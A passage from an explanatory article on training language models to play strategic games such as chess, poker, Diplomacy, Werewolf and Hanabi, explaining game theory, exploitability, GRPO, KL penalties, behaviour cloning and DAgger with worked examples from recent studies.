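# Training language models to play strategic games by imitation and reinforcement learning

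## How a language model plays and learns a game

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the first chess programs of the 1950s. For most of that time, each program played only one game. Stockfish, a chess engine, examines millions of positions per second but cannot play poker. According to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), Libratus, a superhuman poker program, used more than 15 million core-hours of computing.

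A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Nobody designs it for chess or poker in particular, but its training text contains opening manuals, poker forums and rulebooks, so it can read a description of a position and write down a move, though usually a worse one than a specialised program would find. Researchers try to close that gap by training the model on games. An early landmark was Meta's Cicero, which in 2022 reached human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning algorithm. In much of the later work, researchers have trained the language model to choose the moves itself.

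Games suit this kind of training because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the play. Unlike chess, some games also involve bargaining, bluffing and accusing people in ordinary language.

### What a game is

The usual definition comes from game theory. In the version in *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for reinforcement learning research, a game has these parts:

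- players numbered 1 to $n$, sometimes with an extra "chance" player who deals cards or rolls dice with fixed probabilities;
- states $s$, the situations in which someone must act;
- for each state, a set of legal actions $\mathcal{A}(s)$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r_i(s,a,s')$ for each player $i$.

In most games, the player receives a reward only at the end, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is called a terminal reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that a player picks each legal action $a$ in situation $s$. A rollout is one complete playthrough of the game.

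In a game of perfect information, such as chess, the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker, many different histories look the same to a player because they differ only in cards that player cannot see. Simultaneous moves also hide information. If two people write "rock" or "paper" on slips and turn them over together, neither knows the other's choice when making their own, so it makes no difference who wrote first.

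A player's reward depends on the other players' policies as well as its own, so a policy that wins 80% of its games against some opponents may do much worse against others.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

When a game's result depends on the opponent, good play can mean playing the best response, which is the policy that earns the most against the opponent's policy. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round. Paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it averages $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ per round.

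If both players instead pick each option a third of the time, at random, neither can do better by changing. That is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing strategy alone. Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from this condition. Write $\delta_i(\pi)$ for what player $i$ would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. Then

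$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i(\pi).$$

When both players use the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. The exploitability is 1 if both always play rock and 0 at the equilibrium.

An equilibrium policy is hard to exploit, but it can fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each averages zero. Always playing paper would win every round, but that policy is easy to exploit. Equilibrium play also guarantees protection only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With three or more players, someone can play their part of an equilibrium and still do badly because the others are playing parts of a different one.

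Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because that requires searching the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts two-player no-limit poker at about $10^{160}$ decision points. So researchers mostly report win rates against chosen opponents. A heavy loss to any of these opponents proves that the policy is exploitable, but a policy that avoids such losses might still lose heavily to a better opponent.

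### The main games

A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero, and cooperative (*OpenSpiel* calls this "identical interest") if everyone always gets the same reward. Mixed-motive games are in between, with players gaining from working together but also having reasons to turn on each other.

Chess is a zero-sum game with perfect information and no element of chance. Chess players usually measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

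Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player, zero-sum form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. At each turn a player may fold, match the current bet or raise by any amount up to their whole stack. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) uses common match settings, with forced opening bets (blinds) of 50 and 100 chips and stacks of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Results are given in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and strong professionals win about 50 mbb/hand. Players must bet well without knowing the opponent's cards, which means mixing bluffs with strong hands in proportions the opponent cannot exploit. They also need a steady attitude to risk, because luck easily outweighs skill over a short session.

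Diplomacy has seven players, each running a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Thirty-four provinces are supply centers, and whoever holds 18 of them wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) describes a cycle in which players write orders for their armies and fleets, then build or disband units to match the centers they hold. An order tells a unit to hold, move, support another unit or convoy an army across water. Everyone reveals their orders at once, and the game uses no dice. In full-press games players can send each other private messages before ordering, while no-press games allow no messages.

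If nobody reaches 18 centers, a common scoring rule, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) also uses, gives each player the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The scores always add up to one, which makes the game formally purely competitive. But as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out, any two players can gain a great deal from each other, so the game also has the problems of mixed-motive games. A player needs to predict six others who all move at once, while staying unpredictable. They also need allies, since hardly anyone wins alone, and a sense of when an alliance is about to end.

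Werewolf is the standard hidden-role game. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player version with four villagers and two werewolves, who know each other's identity. One villager is a Seer, who learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf. Another is a Witch, who has one potion to save the night's victim and one to poison a player. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and each day the survivors speak in turn and vote to execute one player. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers. The game is cooperative within a team and zero-sum between teams. Villagers have to work out from speeches and votes who is lying, then persuade enough players to vote with them. Werewolves have to mislead the others and keep their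 own claims consistent. A model needs both sets of skills if it plays both sides, as in the Werewolf contest that Kelly (2026) describes for Google DeepMind in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

### From text to a legal move

A language model has no board and no hand to move a piece with. Software has to turn the state into text, pass the text to the model, and turn what comes back into an action. The model writes its response $y$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

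$$\pi_\theta(y \mid s) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid s, y_{<k}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens already written. A parser then extracts the move from the response $y$. Different responses can contain the same move, so the probability of a move is the total probability of all the responses that parse to it. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, a response is reasoning followed by an action, and only the action reaches the game.

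A chess position, for example, can be written as one line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation. After White pushes the king's pawn two squares, the line reads `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`. In the first field, which describes the board, capitals are White's pieces and digits count empty squares. The separate `b` after it means Black is to move. In the experiments in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), each model gets a line like this and returns a move with a short justification in JSON, a structured text format. A program counts the answer as illegal if the move breaks the rules or if the program cannot find a move.

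The way a game handles invalid output has a large effect on results. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play using three commands, which showed the board, listed the legal moves and made a move. A model lost the game if it made three invalid attempts in a row or took ten conversation turns without moving. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning forfeited an average of 72% of their games this way and lost under 3% by checkmate. Those models are old now, but the distinction still matters when interpreting any win rate, because some losses come from failing to follow the required format rather than from playing chess badly.

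Listing the legal moves in the prompt also helps a lot. In *ChessArena* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on chess made legal moves 99.6% of the time with the list and 69.3% without it. OpenAI's o3, playing in the standard mode without the list, broke the rules of chess in only 1.6% of its answers, but the parser could not read 51% of its answers.

Describing a position in Diplomacy takes more text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes each unit to the model along with its neighbours, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centers to capture. The model answers in standard notation, in which "A Par-Pic" sends the army in Paris to Picardy. The software lists every legal order in the prompt, asks again after a bad answer, and orders the unit to hold if that fails. Even so, the game engine rejected 6–14% of orders.

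There is also the sheer number of options. A player may command up to 34 units with around 26 possible orders each, and the number of combinations can pass $10^{64}$. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, get around this by having the model choose for one unit at a time, with the orders already chosen in the prompt:

$$\pi(a^{1:D} \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^{1:d-1}),$$

where $D$ is the number of units. This is the same trick by which a language model writes a sentence without considering every possible sentence.

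The model can still misread the position. Li and colleagues cite a case from the poker benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had a king and a queen with no pair. A parser cannot catch this mistake, because the bet is legal even when the model has misread its cards.

### Three ways to play better

A scaffold can improve a model's play without changing its weights. It may include better instructions, strategic advice, memory of earlier games, or code that filters out poor options. It needs no training data, only knowledge that a person or another model can write down. The effect can be large. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy prompts to push a small model, Devstral-Small, to attack, its wins rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10, though ten games is a small sample.

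Imitation learning changes the model's weights so that it reproduces the actions in recorded play. For a language model, this usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to predict example outputs. It requires records of games by good players, and the model tends to learn their mistakes too.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but the data come from the model's own games. It makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. RL requires no recorded moves, but it does need a working copy of the game, an opponent, and a very large amount of play.

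He and colleagues tried all three methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B, in Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, against the larger Gemma-3-27B. The untrained model won 33% of its games. A strategy playbook that GPT-5 wrote from records of the model's play raised this to 42%. SFT on the winners' turns from 292 games played by stronger models raised it to 57%, and RL starting from the SFT model raised it to 81%. RL used far more games than SFT. Each update took 288 complete playthroughs, and the reported model had gone through 180 updates, or about 52,000 playthroughs. The comparison somewhat favors RL because the model trained against the same opponent it faced in the test.

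### Learning from reward

Most RL for language models rests on the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the weights so that average reward goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

$J$ is the average reward, $\tau$ is a rollout that the current policy played, and $y_t$ is the text the model wrote on its turn $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that makes that text more likely. The advantage $A(\tau)$ is how much better the rollout's reward was than expected. The update makes everything the model wrote in the game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This requires no formula for the game itself, only an engine that reports who won.

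The term $A$ is the reward minus an expected value, called a baseline. With the raw reward instead, lost games would have no influence if a loss scored 0, and training would push up the probability of even the worst play if every game scored something positive. Subtracting the baseline also makes the estimate less noisy. Liu and colleagues, for example, keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, because moving first can be an advantage in itself.

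*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that imitation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows the same kind of gradient as RL, with the advantage fixed at 1 and the text taken from a dataset. SFT can therefore only make recorded moves more likely. RL can also make bad moves less likely, but only those the model itself plays.

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a very common way to get the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without it. It plays several rollouts from the same start and compares them:

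$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts of one Werewolf deal, with the same seats and roles, end in a win (reward 1) and six in a loss (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$ when dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each win therefore gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each loss $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one rollout had won, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces each win more strongly when wins are rarer.

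If all eight rollouts lose, or all eight win, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight games. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations, and the problem is worst on tasks that are far too easy or far too difficult. A model with a 5% chance of winning each rollout loses all eight about two-thirds of the time ($0.95^8 = 0.66$). This is one practical reason to start with imitation, so that the model wins some games before RL begins.

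The method also assigns credit crudely. In He and colleagues' version, every turn the model takes in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes a foolish accusation on day one more likely if the villagers happen to win on day three. This averages out only over many rollouts, because foolish accusations occur more often in losses.

GRPO also limits the size of each step. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model played the rollout. The objective uses the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A$, where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a winning rollout stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%.

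### The KL penalty

Nothing in a win-or-loss reward keeps a model's messages readable or its moves well formed, except so far as unreadable messages lose games. Many training runs therefore add a cost for moving away from a reference policy, often the SFT model from which RL began. The cost is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

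The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is zero when the two agree. Suppose a position offers two moves, and the trained policy plays one of them 90% of the time. If the reference plays each move half the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference plays the trained policy's preferred move only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.82. So the penalty is fairly small when the model settles on one of the reference's usual moves, and much larger when it favours a move the reference almost never plays.

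A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the tokens the model generated, using $x - \log x - 1$ for each token, where $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This expression is never negative, and it is zero only when the two probabilities match.

Researchers have not settled on how strongly to apply the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and He and colleagues used 0.02 with the frozen SFT model as the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a model on mathematics and coding by RL, used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. With a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can eventually drift. Many implementations omit the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

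In games with human partners, the choice of reference policy affects cooperation as well as stability. A reference policy learned from human play, as in the Diplomacy method piKL, keeps a player that maximises reward close to moves that people recognise and can cooperate with.

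## Learning from recorded play

The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded move as the right answer to the situation in which the expert chose it. Given $N$ recorded situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that the expert took in them, training minimises the log loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

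For a language model, the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the learner receives no reward. It gets no information about who won or how bad the other moves would have been.

The loss is lowest when the probability the model assigns to each action matches that action's frequency in the records. For example, if a poker professional raised 70% of the time in a recurring situation and called 30% of the time, a model with the same split would have a loss of 0.61, while a model that raised 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.39. In principle, then, behaviour cloning copies a player's mixture of moves and not just their most frequent one, but in practice this depends a lot on the records.

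### Whose moves to copy

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a model on Maugin's own play as a professional in Spin & Go, a short three-player poker tournament in which everyone starts with 25 big blinds. They used 320,000 decisions from 8,800 tournaments he played between 2018 and 2020, with each decision written as a line of text. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B matched his exact action and bet size in 80% of the decisions held back for testing. A perfect score is impossible because Maugin varied his play in identical situations, adapted to his opponents and sometimes made mistakes.

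Human records like these are useful for training because they include real opponents and their odd bets. They also include the expert's bad habits, which the data doesn't label. Records of weak players are worse. Maugin and Cazenave note that an earlier model, PokerGPT, learned from low-stakes games recorded from a spectator's view, so the players' private cards were often missing. Without those cards, it is hard for a model to learn when to bluff.

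A solver, which is a program that computes approximate equilibrium play, avoids most of the mistakes. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POKERBENCH*, used solvers to label 560,000 training situations and another 11,000 for testing. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 110,000 of the training situations. Its choice of action (ignoring bet size) then matched the solver's in 81% of the test situations. The same model had managed 40% when prompted with a few examples, and GPT-4 managed 66%. The improvement carried over into play: the final model beat an early checkpoint of itself by 51 big blinds per 100 hands over 50,000 hands. (One big blind per 100 hands is 10 mbb/hand.)

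Solver data is limited to the situations that somebody chooses to solve. Zhuang and colleagues kept only situations where one action had a probability above 50%. They also balanced the actions in the later betting rounds, because folding is naturally so common there that a model could do well by folding nearly every time. The solver hands in SpinGPT's second stage of training had no betting before the flop (the first three shared cards) and only two active players. Maugin and Cazenave mixed in 50,000 of the human hands so that the model would not lose its ability to play the rest of the game.

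When a game has no good solver, a stronger language model can supply the records and written reasons for each move. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tried this in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The players have a limited stock of hints about colours and numbers, and together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25.

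Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score rose by about 21%, from 4.8 to 5.8, after fine-tuning on games played by o3 and Grok-3 Mini. The prompts contained strategic advice and a list of what each card could be. The best reasoning models averaged 15–18. Nearly all the improvement came in games with two and three players, with little or none in games with four and five. The model learned basic habits, such as playing 1s early and taking risks on the last turn, but it also became overconfident, which ended some of the larger games early. There were only five test games for each number of players, so the difference in improvement between smaller and larger games could partly be chance.

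In one published transcript, the fine-tuned model copied a good move but gave a faulty reason for it. On the first turn, the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both safe to play. The original model wrote at length that hints were useless because the partner already knew those cards, which is false in Hanabi, then gave a pointless hint about 3s. The fine-tuned model gave the right hint, about 1s, and the partner played one, but the model wrote that the hint would identify exactly one card, when it identified two.

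Ramesh and colleagues also had o3's ratings of every legal move. They trained the original model by GRPO, rewarding each move it chose with o3's rating of that move, and it gained 7.5 points. The two runs used different data, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the method alone. Still, ratings show which alternatives are bad, and a record of o3's moves doesn't.

### Copying only the winners

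If the available records come from players of mixed ability, an obvious step is to keep only the games that were won, or only the winners' turns. He et al. did this with Werewolf. This filtering is easy because it requires no solver or judge, but it relies on a win to show that the moves were good.

In an example hand of two-player hold'em, there is one card to come, the pot holds 100 chips, and the opponent bets their last 100. The other player has two hearts, two more are on the table, and only a fifth heart will win. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so a call wins 19.6% of the time. A call gains 200 chips when it wins and loses 100 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 41 chips. Folding loses nothing more, so it is the right play.

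Now suppose the records contain this situation 1,000 times, with 900 folds and 100 calls. About 20 of the calls win. Every fold gives up the pot and so counts as a loss. A filter that keeps only winning hands therefore removes all 900 folds and about 80 calls, and leaves 20 calls. A model trained on what remains learns to call every time. In general, the filtered data contain each action in the proportion

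$$\pi_{\text{win}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s,a')},$$

which takes no account of how much a loss costs.

Because one bad decision rarely decides a match, filtering whole matches instead of hands does less damage, but it also does less to separate good moves from bad ones. In team games, the filter keeps poor play by anyone whose team won anyway.

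*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines a related problem in methods that train a model to predict which moves lead to a desired result. One of its test games is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The learner can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it can try to stack four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. A collection of quick wins would consist largely of gambles that succeeded. Reinforcement learning addresses this by counting the failures too. In the poker example, the 80 losing calls would lower the probability of calling.

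### When the copy leaves the records

Even a flawless set of expert games covers only the positions that experts reach. A copy makes some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a position where it has few examples to go on, so it makes more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let the copy differ from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the positions that the expert reaches, and let each move cost at most 1. Over a game of $T$ moves,

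$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. One factor of $T$ is there because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ moves, and the other because it can spoil up to $T$ moves.

With an error rate of 1% per move, the copy would make an average of 0.4 mistakes in a 40-move game if mistakes had no lasting effect. If every move after the first mistake were also a mistake, the average would be 7.2. In an 80-move game, the first average would double to 0.8 and the second would rise to 25.

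SpinGPT shows how badly a model trained by imitation can play in unfamiliar positions, although here the test created those positions. Maugin and Cazenave matched the version trained only on human play against Slumbot, an established poker program that plays with stacks of 200 big blinds. Going all-in is often correct with 25 big blinds or fewer, but SpinGPT kept doing it with 200 and lost heavily. They then added a rule that replaced each all-in bet with a smaller one. With that rule, SpinGPT won 13.4 ± 12.9 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands. The interval only just excludes zero, and the researchers chose the rule after seeing the losses.

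The quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues show that it applies less widely than researchers had supposed. In a game with only a terminal reward, a player can lose only once, however many bad moves follow the first, and this removes one factor of $T$. They also prove that with log loss, the number of expert games needed for a given quality of play need not grow with the length of the game. The proof requires that the total reward is bounded, one network chooses every move, and the network can represent the expert exactly. The last condition is doubtful for language models, since an 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to reproduce a solver's strategy exactly. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitating networks worse relative to the expert.

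Ross and colleagues' own solution is to collect the missing records. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Train a policy on the expert's games.
2. Let that policy play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In the basic version, the learner's moves decide how the game continues, and the expert's answers don't affect it. The dataset therefore gradually fills with positions that result from the learner's mistakes, along with the expert's advice on handling them. The learner then does worse than the expert by about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair the damage within a few moves, $u$ is small and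 the gap grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If a mistake is beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary cloning.

DAgger also needs an expert that can supply moves for many new game situations, so it can work with a chess engine or poker solver but not with only a file of old tournament hands.

### Where the opponent can lead the copy

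A model trained to imitate recorded play can face situations missing from its training data without making a mistake, because its opponent's moves can lead there. Zhuang and colleagues played their fine-tuned Llama against GPT-4 for 1,000 hands. GPT-4 agreed with the solver less often than Llama did but won by 22 big blinds per 100 hands. Some of its profit came from "donk" bets, in which the player who must act first bets into the player who led the betting before the flop. Solvers seldom make this bet, so the training data contained few examples of how to answer it. GPT-4 made it in 15 hands and won all 15. Llama was also too passive, betting or raising 0.31 times per round on the flop and turn (the second and third betting rounds), compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.

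A thousand hands are too few to show which model was better. If the results varied as much as in SpinGPT's match with Slumbot, the margin of error would be about ±71 big blinds per 100 hands. The donk bets are more informative, despite the small sample, because they reveal a specific gap in the data. Zhuang and colleagues could have filled that gap by adding a solver's actions for the positions that came up in the match, as in DAgger.

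*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that no training method can fill such gaps from the records alone. The proof uses a family of two-player games that differ only in what happens after one position, which the experts never reach. The expert records are identical for all the games, so any learner must play the same way in all of them. In some of them, the opponent can steer play into that position and win about as much as the game allows. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that a copy can match the frequencies of the experts' positions and actions exactly and still be highly exploitable. Cloning is safer when the expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, but poker has none.

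### Copying a player who bluffs at random

Imitation can also fail even in positions that the records cover. In many games of imperfect information, equilibrium play is random, so a copy that always picks the most likely move no longer plays the equilibrium. Kuhn poker is small enough to show this exactly.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a check, the second player may also check or bet one chip. If both players check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold.

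Suppose the first player has checked. The second player should always bet a king and check a queen. With a jack, which can never win a showdown, they should bet with some probability $b$ as a bluff. To find $b$, consider a first player who holds a queen and faces a bet. The bettor has a king or a jack, and those cards were equally likely at the deal, so the chance of a jack is now $b/(1+b)$. Calling costs one chip and stands to win the three in the pot, so compared with folding it is worth

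$$\frac{3b - 1}{1+b}.$$

This is zero at $b = 1/3$, where calling and folding are equally good for a player with the queen. That player should always fold if there is less bluffing, so betting the king earns nothing extra, and should always call if there is more.

A copy that always takes the expert's likelier move never bluffs with a jack, because the expert checks with it two times in three. In equilibrium, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A second player who stops bluffing but changes nothing else loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to a best-responding opponent. The copy also always folds a queen to a bet, because the equilibrium player calls only one time in three. With both faults, it loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response.

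Accuracy tests do not detect this, and in fact give it a higher score. In the jack position, always checking matches the expert's recorded move 67% of the time, while a perfect copy of the expert, which bluffs at random one time in three, matches it only 56% ($\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}$).

A model trained with log loss would learn the right mixture of actions if the records contained it, and would play that mixture if it sampled from its own probabilities. PokerBench gives one correct action per situation, so its labels contain no mixtures. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, also largely removes mixtures from the model's play. At a temperature of 0.1, which Zhuang and colleagues used for the prompted models, a one-token action with probability 1/3 is chosen about once in 1,000 times if the alternative has probability 2/3.

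SpinGPT's second training stage has the same difficulty. For each of 270,000 solver hands, Maugin and Cazenave labeled the action with the highest expected value as correct. But when an equilibrium mixes two actions, their expected values are equal, since otherwise the player would always take the better one. Small numerical errors in the solver then determine which action gets the label, and the label doesn't record how often the equilibrium plays each action.

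Maugin and Cazenave describe SpinGPT's second training stage as reinforcement learning with ORPO, a name shared by two unrelated methods. They cite *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose method learns a model of how the environment responds and trains a policy on simulated play. SpinGPT has no such component. They describe supervised fine-tuning that also favours the solver's action over worse ones, which fits the odds ratio preference optimization that Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced in *ORPO*. They also ran the training in LlamaFactory, a software package whose ORPO trainer implements this second method, according to *LlamaFactory* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). So the citation is almost certainly a mix-up, and the second stage, during which the model plays no games of its own, is closer to imitation of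 a solver than to RL.

The loss that Hong and colleagues use adds a second term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is a rejected one, $\lambda$ is a weight and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. $P$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the preferred answer has $P = 0.6$ and the rejected one has $P = 0.3$, their odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the second term is $0.25\lambda$. If the two are equally likely, it is $0.69\lambda$. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers alone, without this term, the probability of the rejected answers also rose.

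After the second stage, SpinGPT beat its earlier version by 13.2 ± 7.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, in a format where the players swap cards to reduce luck. Failing to mix actions where needed would make a version more exploitable, but Maugin and Cazenave did not report exploitability for either one.

### Losing variety in board games

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured how fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's moves. They used tic-tac-toe and three variants on other boards, where a solver can find every optimal move (by a limited search in the largest game). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two kinds of data with the same positions and number of examples. One kind gave only the first optimal move on the solver's list for each position, while the other gave all the optimal moves. Each kind came with and without written reasoning.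 They then tested the models on 200 positions per game, half of them new, and sampled eight moves for each position.

Their measure of variety is entropy, which is zero for a model that always plays the same move and 1 bit for one that chooses evenly between two. Better play leaves less room for variety, so they also calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. With $k$ optimal moves among $n$ legal ones, and a probability $p$ of choosing an optimal move, it is

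$$H^{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $p$. With four optimal moves out of six, for example, a model that is always right can still have an entropy of 2 bits.

Training on single moves improved accuracy but brought entropy close to zero when the model reasoned before answering. Minimizing the loss should lower entropy, since the data showed only one move per position. More surprisingly, entropy fell in the first few passes through the data, well before accuracy was high, and ended up far below the maximum. Training on all optimal moves preserved more variety but often left the model less accurate when it did not reason first. Combining all optimal moves with reasoning worked best.

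Raising the temperature after fine-tuning did little to restore the variety. When the temperature went from 0.3 to 0.8, the entropy of games rose by 0.73 for the original model but by only 0.09 for the model fine-tuned on single moves.

These results come from tiny games and a single model. In tic-tac-toe, a player loses nothing by always choosing the same optimal move, but this becomes a problem if reinforcement learning follows, because a model that plays nearly the same game every time gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

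## How imitation prepares a model for reinforcement learning: evidence from chess

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model never finds a good move, so most training runs start with imitation. It is less clear whether imitation only has to teach the model to find the right move occasionally, or whether it must also teach how each move changes the position and how to use written reasoning to choose between moves.

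Chess is well suited to studying how imitation prepares a model for reinforcement learning because an engine such as Stockfish can grade every legal move in any position. Researchers can therefore see which moves became more likely during training and how good those moves were, as well as whether the model wins.

### Three ways to reward a move

Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, define a dense reward, meaning one that follows every move, as the change in this evaluation:

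$$r_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the engine's evaluation from the player's side, and $s_{t+1}$ is the position after the opponent's reply. A player whose mistake cuts a 150-centipawn lead to 30 gets a reward of −120. Good moves usually score close to zero, because the engine's evaluation is already based on good play by both sides.

A puzzle reward is simpler, giving 1 for the solution and 0 for anything else. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the model learns nothing from them, whereas an engine could still grade the wrong moves by how bad they were. The result of a whole game gives even less information about any one move.

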